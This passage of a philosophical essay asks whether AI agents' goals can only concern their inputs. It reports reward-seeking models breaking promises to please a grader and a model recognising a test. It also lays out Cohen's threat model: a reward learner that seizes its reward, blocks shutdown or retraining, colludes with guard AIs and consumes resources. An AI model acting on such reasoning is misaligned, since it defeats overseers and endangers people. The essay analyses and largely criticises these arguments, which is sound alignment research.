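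This is the best evidence so far that some artificial agents follow the signal when they know it differs from what their developers want. But it doesn't support the claim that they must. The early and late versions of o3 both learned about the world through text, but training made the late version far more sensitive to what the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues also trained copies of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and their measurements mostly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. The exception was the copy trained to please users, which still leaned towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

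A model that follows the grader may not have a percept-based goal. When developers train a language model in this way, the reward normally changes the model's parameters and doesn't appear in the text it reads. In the experiment with the promise, the model acted on a belief about how a grader would judge its work, and wasn't producing a signal that it would later receive. If a model's goal is a high score that it will never see, that goal is about the world outside its percepts. A student can similarly want to pass an exam even if she will die before the results come out.

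### What the test leaves open

Højmark and colleagues' method doesn't distinguish between a model that wants a high score for its own sake and one that wants it as a means to something else. For example, a model might try to please its grader so that further training doesn't change some other goal. Either model would break the promise when it believed that the grader rewarded doing so. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* says of the late version of o3 that "we can't tell what it is". Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as wanting reward itself, and that they carry different risks.

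The same problem affects a result suggesting that an agent values the world. A robot that keeps watering when the picture no longer responds may care about the plant, or it may expect the engineer to reward it next week. We could test this by telling the robot that the engineer has left for good, but the test would work only if the robot believed us. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognise such tests. In one case, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a trap and submitted the code that the user would have wanted. We can infer little from its choice about what it would do if it thought nobody was checking.

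Training a model to change its beliefs may also change it in other ways. Both sets of documents made the early version of o3 much less likely to break its promise, perhaps because they all discussed honesty. Højmark and colleagues therefore rely on the difference between the two copies rather than on either figure alone. Their evidence that reinforcement learning makes models follow the grader comes from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short.

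Finally, a test that makes the robot choose between a picture and a plant can't show whether it wants the plant to live or only wants to believe that it does. To distinguish those goals, we would have to offer the robot something like the greenhouse plan, in which the plant lives but the robot ends up believing that it died. This might be easier to arrange with a language model than with a person. An experimenter could let the model choose between two repairs to a user's program, one that works but produces a false error message and one that fails but produces a false report of success. If the experimenter also deleted the model's notes on which repair it had chosen, the model would end up with a false belief either way, and it would have to decide beforehand whether it preferred the working program or the report of success.

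## Claims about AI goals that rest on the argument

People often use an AI system's inputs to predict what it will want, without testing the prediction. The most sweeping prediction is that any sufficiently capable AI will end up controlling its own inputs. Curt Welch came close to this prediction in the 2011 exchange with Tyler, arguing that a clever enough machine will see that it can tamper with the part of itself that computes its score.

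Welch moves from what the machine can access to what it values by pointing out that the part of the machine that chooses responds only to that score. But the program JGWeissman recommends also responds only to its score, and it has no reason to rewrite its scoring rule because it judges that plan by its current rule. Some engineers deliberately use this fact in their designs. In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues ask whether capable reinforcement learners will "always" find ways to shortcut their reward signal, and look for designs that give the learners no reason to. In one such design, described in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, the agent uses its current reward function to judge every plan, including plans to change that function. This removes the incentive to rewrite the function, but a robot whose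 current function is computed from the camera picture would still have an incentive to hang up the photograph.

Apart from the argument about percepts, there is another reason to expect capable agents to guard their inputs. A robot that wants a living plant needs accurate pictures of it, so it might lock the camera away to prevent tampering. It might also take over its reward button to stop people from retraining it to want something else.

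### When the evidence fits two goals

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a similar conclusion with a better argument. They consider an idealised agent whose observations inform it about its goal, and find that it can never separate the message from what the message is about. If we send a large reward because something in the world pleases us, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased us, and "no observation can refute that". Their argument relies on the ambiguity of the agent's evidence and doesn't assume that goals must be about percepts.

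Cohen gives a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Two models fit everything the agent has seen. The reward equals the number on the box in the distal model and the number in the camera's image in the proximal model. The agent can test them by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It will then receive the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model and shows the agent an easy way to get reward.

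Cohen is explicit about what has to be true for this to happen and end badly:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out thinking that the distal model is far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Testing the two models is cheap.
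5. The agent's possible actions are varied enough that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including us, at any contest that it is possible to win.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how likely the agent thinks the proximal model is and how many steps it has left. Suppose, for illustration, that honest work earns 0.7 per step, that the paper would earn 1 per step if the proximal model is right, and that testing means giving up one step's reward of 0.7. An agent that gives the proximal model a 1% chance and has 1,000 steps left should test, because it expects to gain 0.01 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 3, which is more than 0.7. With only five steps left, it expects to gain 0.015, so it shouldn't test. If it gives the proximal model a chance of one in a billion, testing is worthwhile only if more than two billion steps remain.

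Cohen thinks that a chess program, however strong, would probably be in this last position. "I get a reward when I win" is a much simpler model than one involving a planet, a computer and a tamperable link between them, and it is hard to see which pawn moves would test one model against the other. So even on Cohen's account, a very capable agent may never try to control its inputs. His argument is about agents that have to understand cameras and computers anyway, for which the proximal model adds little complexity.

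The sheet of paper shows only what causes the reward, which the designers already knew. Consider a new employee at a plant nursery who learns what the owner wants from the owner's nods. If the owner nods at a convincing photograph of a fern, the employee will infer that the nods depend on what the owner sees. She won't infer that the nursery sells photographs, because she distinguishes what causes a nod from what a nod is evidence of. An agent could similarly hold that its reward equals the number the camera sees and that the designers sent the reward as information about the box. This model makes the same predictions as the proximal model, so the sheet of paper can't refute it.

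An ordinary reinforcement learner doesn't need this third model, because it picks whichever actions it predicts will bring the most reward. It therefore had a percept-based goal from the start, and only learned from the test how to achieve it. But if an agent treats reward purely as evidence, no observation can refute either the idea that the designers wanted the reward sent or the idea that they wanted a better world. The agent's actions will depend on how plausible it found each idea to begin with, so the argument depends mostly on the third assumption.

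Designers might try to influence this starting point. One of the interviewers suggests holding up the paper several times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the agent would learn this through another signal, such as a button. The model "the reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button" would then fit all the data. This model is more complicated than the original proximal model, though, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether enough such complications could make an agent ignore models of this kind.

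Critics mostly object to an earlier step, and deny that an advanced agent would be trying to maximise reward at all. The interviewer puts this in terms of a litter of ten dogs. If a breeder always breeds from the dog that does a trick best, later dogs will do the trick well without ever learning that anyone was selecting them. Cohen answers with an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. It can do well only by finding out what raises the score in each new game, so it has to treat the score as evidence about what to aim for. He also doubts that anything could collect far more reward than any person could without trying to. (The argument that training by reward produces a desire for reward is a different one, since it depends on how training works and not on what an agent can observe.)

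Cohen's answer works for agents that have to discover new objectives as they go, but it doesn't show that they would follow the score in every situation. Critics give the example of a monk who believes that a drug would feel more rewarding than meditation but refuses it because it would change what he cares about. The monk has thought of the proximal hypothesis and could easily test it, but he doesn't because he judges the experiment by his present values.

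The argument also does not cover systems that only imitate people. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter examine six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten our survival, and explain why they think each is wrong. So although they are among the people most worried that some capable AIs will seize their inputs, they do not support the claim that every capable AI must.

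### Why wanting only inputs need not be harmless

Cohen argues that if a robot that wants only a green picture cared about the long run, it would not be safe to leave alone, even after it had hung up its photograph. People would notice the dying plant, take down the photograph and switch the robot off. An agent that set its reward memory to the maximum would have the same problem, because someone might reset the memory the next day. To keep its reward high for a million years, the agent would have to make sure that nobody could ever interfere and prepare for other threats such as comets.

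Such an agent never finishes protecting its reward, because it can always reduce the remaining risk of losing it. Cohen says it would cut that risk from one in a million to one in ten million if it could. This takes energy, which people also need to grow food. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with human survival.

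Using other AIs to guard against the agent may not help. If the guards would also seize their own rewards given the chance, the most capable agent can offer to secure their rewards along with its own, and they have no reason to refuse.

This conclusion requires an agent that puts great weight on the distant future and never settles for good enough. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards has no reason to build a comet defence. Critics have asked why an agent would need all the available energy instead of a comfortable amount, and the answer depends on whether its designers gave it any reason to stop. The conclusion also rests on the large assumption that one agent could take over. The argument is not specific to agents that value percepts, since an agent that wanted the world to be good might also seek power to keep it that way, as Cohen acknowledges. But it does show that a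 system that cares only about its own signals will not necessarily leave everything else alone.

### Language models and text

Another common claim is that a language model sees only text, so its goals can only concern text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, come close to this claim. They argue that words get their meaning partly from speakers' intentions, and that language models lack the kind of intentions required. Because the models are trained to predict tokens (the short strings of characters into which software divides text), the paper says that "if they have implicit intentions, they intend to predict the masked token". Elsewhere, the paper argues that a model has no information about the things words refer to, because it is trained on text alone.

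Both inferences draw a conclusion about what a system's states can be about from what the system receives or what trained it. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people's intentions are mostly about other things, such as making dinner. Similarly, if a model has intentions, we can't infer them from its training objective.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also give two more specific reasons. They say that a model encodes "bat" the same way whether it means the animal or the sports equipment, and that it has no way to determine whether its numbers stand for words, amino acids or the brain activity of a fish. The first point is true of the vector (the list of numbers) that a model initially looks up for a word. But each layer recalculates that vector using the surrounding words, so "bat" ends up with different vectors in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket. The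 second point applies to brains as well. A nerve cell in the visual cortex receives electrical impulses much like those that travel from the ear, with no label marking them as coming from an eye. People can still see, so the lack of a label doesn't rule out representing the world.

Many current models also take in images and sound, but this doesn't solve the problem for anyone who accepts the claim about text. According to *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025), models with sensory data would still have only mediated access to the world. Someone who thinks that text cuts a model off from the world because it is only a signal should say the same about pictures, and about the light that reaches a person's eyes. The claim about text then becomes the general argument about percepts.

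*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes a long causal chain from the world to a language model's outputs. Things in the world shape what people do and how they talk, which shapes the training data and, through it, the model's parameters and outputs. The plant robot's chain of light, voltages and image files is shorter, but neither chain gives the system direct contact with a plant. Rhee concludes that language models may refer to things in a limited, second-hand way, without understanding them as people do. Part of the evidence is research that finds patterns of activity inside trained models tied to particular entities. A model can also distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, which would be puzzling if it kept track only of the word.

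The philosophical dispute has mostly been about names. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words refer to things because the words in the text it learned from already have a history of referring to them. In one of their examples, retold by Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a woman who has never heard of Peano reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Her only belief about him is false, since Gödel proved it. Yet when she repeats the claim, she is wrong about Peano and not about someone else.

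Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Saul Kripke, who developed the theory of reference that both sides rely on, gave the example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. That person uses the same word, but not to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any intention needed for borrowing must be very lightweight, and that nobody has clearly shown that models can't have it. They admit they have no clear argument that models do have it.

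In *Babbling stochastic parrots?* (2025), Koch defends a similar account for names and for words like "gold". In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), Green calls the strategy needlessly controversial and prefers an account based on J. L. Austin's work on what speakers do with words. Koch has since defended the original account in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2025).

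Neither outcome of this dispute would show what a model wants. The name "Peano" on a photocopied page still refers to Peano, though the photocopier has no goals, and a dog can want its ball without having a word for it. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that models have no suitable intentions, the natural conclusion is that models have no goals of that kind, rather than that they have goals about text.

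More relevant evidence comes from cases that copying can't explain. *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) discusses models that make up new names for new things. Earlier text can't have given these names their reference. The examples would make sense if the models had beliefs, desires and intentions, although other explanations may be possible. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) also uses research on models' internal workings to answer the worry about text, but treats whether models have the kind of desires involved in complex plans as a separate question. A shopping agent that cared only about text would be as content with a forged order confirmation as with a real one, if both contained the same words. Particular agents can be tested for this, and the late version of o3, which acted on its beliefs about a grader, seems to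 have been responding to more than the words in front of it.

### Assuming that a system wants what its designers meant

Even if the argument about percepts fails and goals can be about the world, it doesn't follow that a system's goal is the one its designers had in mind. According to *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a model's outputs can get their meaning from the designers' intentions. That may be right about outputs, but intentions can give something a meaning without giving it a goal, as the highway authority's intentions do for a road sign.

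One question in the Hear This Idea interview contains an innocent form of the mistake. Why not simply tell the agent that its goal is to make the world better, not to make the number go up? Cohen replies that this adds a sentence to the actions and observations in the agent's program, but nobody has a convincing way to turn that sentence into a rule for choosing actions. Language models have since weakened this reply, because they often follow written instructions. But they learned to do so from examples and ratings, so we can still ask whether they learned to do what the instructions mean or to produce whatever gets a good rating.

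Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, sets out the difficulty in Arbital's entry on environmental goals, which turns its example of an apricot on a plate into a toy problem. Hidden variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. The agent receives a complicated percept, like a video feed, and a simple reward. During training, the designers restrict the agent's actions so that only the first few hidden variables can change, and under this restriction the reward always matches E₁. After they lift the restriction, the agent can get the reward without an apricot by changing some of the other variables, and this is easier than getting it with an apricot.

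The simplest version has two hidden variables. Let E₂ be 1 when something is wedging the reward button down, and suppose the agent's arm can't reach the button during training.

| Situation | Apricot (E₁) | Wedged button (E₂) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, plate full | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Training, plate empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training, agent wedges the button | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two training rows are equally good evidence for the goals "put an apricot on the plate" and "get the reward". An agent that learned the apricot goal will ignore the button later, while one that learned the reward goal will wedge it. Yudkowsky expects current methods to produce the reward goal.

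He rules out some easy solutions. An agent that stops learning after training would never discover the button, but it wouldn't count as a solution, because the agent has to get better at providing apricots as its abilities grow. The agent must also gain the ability to interfere with its own percepts, for example by putting a television screen in front of the camera. Without that ability, it might have learned to pursue some feature of the video that happens always to accompany a real apricot, and the designers would mistake this for success.

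One approach is to add a second signal that marks rewards the agent got by faking. The designers give the agent new ways to cheat, use the signal to discourage each one, then switch the signal off and see whether the agent has learned to avoid cheating in general. Another approach is to find a training method that identifies E₁ itself among the causes of the percepts. Yudkowsky prefers this approach, for a good reason. If a stranger starts tampering with the reward button, an agent that has learned only not to tamper might do nothing about it, while an agent that wants apricots should carry on providing them.

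Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* describes the same problem in teaching an AI its goal. When we show an AI a strawberry through a webcam and label the image, we mean that a strawberry is causing the image. The AI might instead learn that the label applies to the arrangement of pixels, and could then meet its goal by holding a picture up to the webcam. Both interpretations fit every labelled example if all the strawberries were real.

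Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. He wrote that there is no known way to use rewards, sense data and the other tools of current training to give a system goals about particular things in the environment, rather than about fairly shallow functions of its inputs. This resembles the argument about percepts, but his claim is about what engineers know how to do. He says that the obstacles on his list are not impossibilities, and that humans ended up with goals that are at least partly about their surroundings.

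As further support, he argues that whatever we want a webcam to show, there are possible worlds in which it shows that and we are all dead. This is hard to dispute, and it means that giving a very powerful agent the goal of any particular webcam image would be dangerous. But this is a reason not to want such an agent to have a percept-based goal, and it doesn't show that training will produce that kind of goal.

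Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, replied that human learning is evidence that the problem has a solution. The parts of the brain that produce reward have no more direct access to the world than a robot does, yet people grow up caring about their families and their dogs. Since this happens in so many people, some process must reliably cause it, and researchers can try to identify it. Turner complains that his colleagues tend to dismiss the human case because brains are a messy collection of ad hoc evolutionary fixes, instead of asking how people come to care about things in the world, a question that is guaranteed to have an answer.

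The experiments on empathy and giving suggest that Turner is right about people, at least in that many seem to give outcomes some weight. It is less clear how much this helps an engineer. Parents can be fairly confident that their daughter will grow up to care about something beyond her own experiences, but they can't choose what. If they reward her for practising the piano, she may come to love music, or applause, or neither. Yudkowsky needs a method that gives a system one chosen goal and preserves that goal as the system becomes far more capable. Others who have looked for mechanisms in human learning doubt that the ones they found would scale. Turner's evidence refutes the claim that learning from signals can't produce goals about the world, but it doesn't yet provide the method Yudkowsky needs.

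John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, pointed out a difficulty, which he calls the pointers problem, that would remain even if we had such a method. People's values are about things as people conceive of them. Suppose an AI shows you pictures from two possible worlds and asks which world you prefer. In one of them, a genocide is taking place in a country that none of the pictures show. You rank the worlds equally, although you would much prefer the one without the genocide. If the AI shows you a mass grave and you object, it might learn only that you don't like being shown such things. To do what you want, it has to infer what you care about from your judgements about a few pictures.

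The AI may also find nothing in the world that matches what a person values. Wentworth imagines someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are, so a reassuring message from the AI wouldn't be enough. But there are no ghosts for the AI to make happy. A more ordinary problem arises if an AI describes the world entirely in terms of quantum fields. An apricot is a pattern in those fields, but the pattern isn't labeled "apricot", and the designers have to find it before they can tell the AI to value it. Hibbard's agent faced a small version of this task when it had to match a description to something in its learned model.

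### An agent that rereads its own goal

Suppose the plant robot, whose goal is to keep its plant alive, comes across the argument about percepts. It reasons that its only evidence has ever been pictures, so its goal must always have been about pictures, and it therefore gets out the photograph.

The robot is right about its camera but has learned nothing about its goal. It would know the plant only through pictures whether it valued the plant or the pictures, so the fact that it does is equally likely either way:

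P(only pictures | goal is the plant) = P(only pictures | goal is the picture) = 1

By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses does not change their probabilities. If the robot was 95% confident that its goal was about the plant, it should still be 95% confident after accepting that it sees the world through a camera. The agent in Cohen and colleagues' argument differs because its designers left it to work out its goal from rewards that fit both readings.

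Even real doubt about whether its goal is the plant or the picture might not justify the robot in hanging up the photograph. In the earlier example with the imperfect camera, watering gave a 0.8 chance of a living plant and a 0.77 chance of a green picture, while the photograph gave chances of 0.1 and 1. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 30% chance that its goal is the picture, and weights the two scores accordingly. Watering is then worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.77 = 0.79, and the photograph is worth 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37. The photograph would be the better choice only if the robot were more than 75% sure that it wanted only the picture.

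If the robot instead decided to adopt the new goal, whatever its old one was, that would be a bad plan by its current goal, because the plant would probably die. If its goal had been the picture all along, it would have hung up the photograph as soon as it saw that it could, without needing a philosophical argument. The argument also gives the robot no reason to stop at the picture, since it has access to the picture only through files and numbers in its own memory.

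A bad argument might still persuade the robot, as bad arguments sometimes persuade people, and language models' training text surely includes this one. But the robot can first predict what acting on the argument would do to the plant. If it wants the plant to live, that prediction is a good reason to check the argument again.
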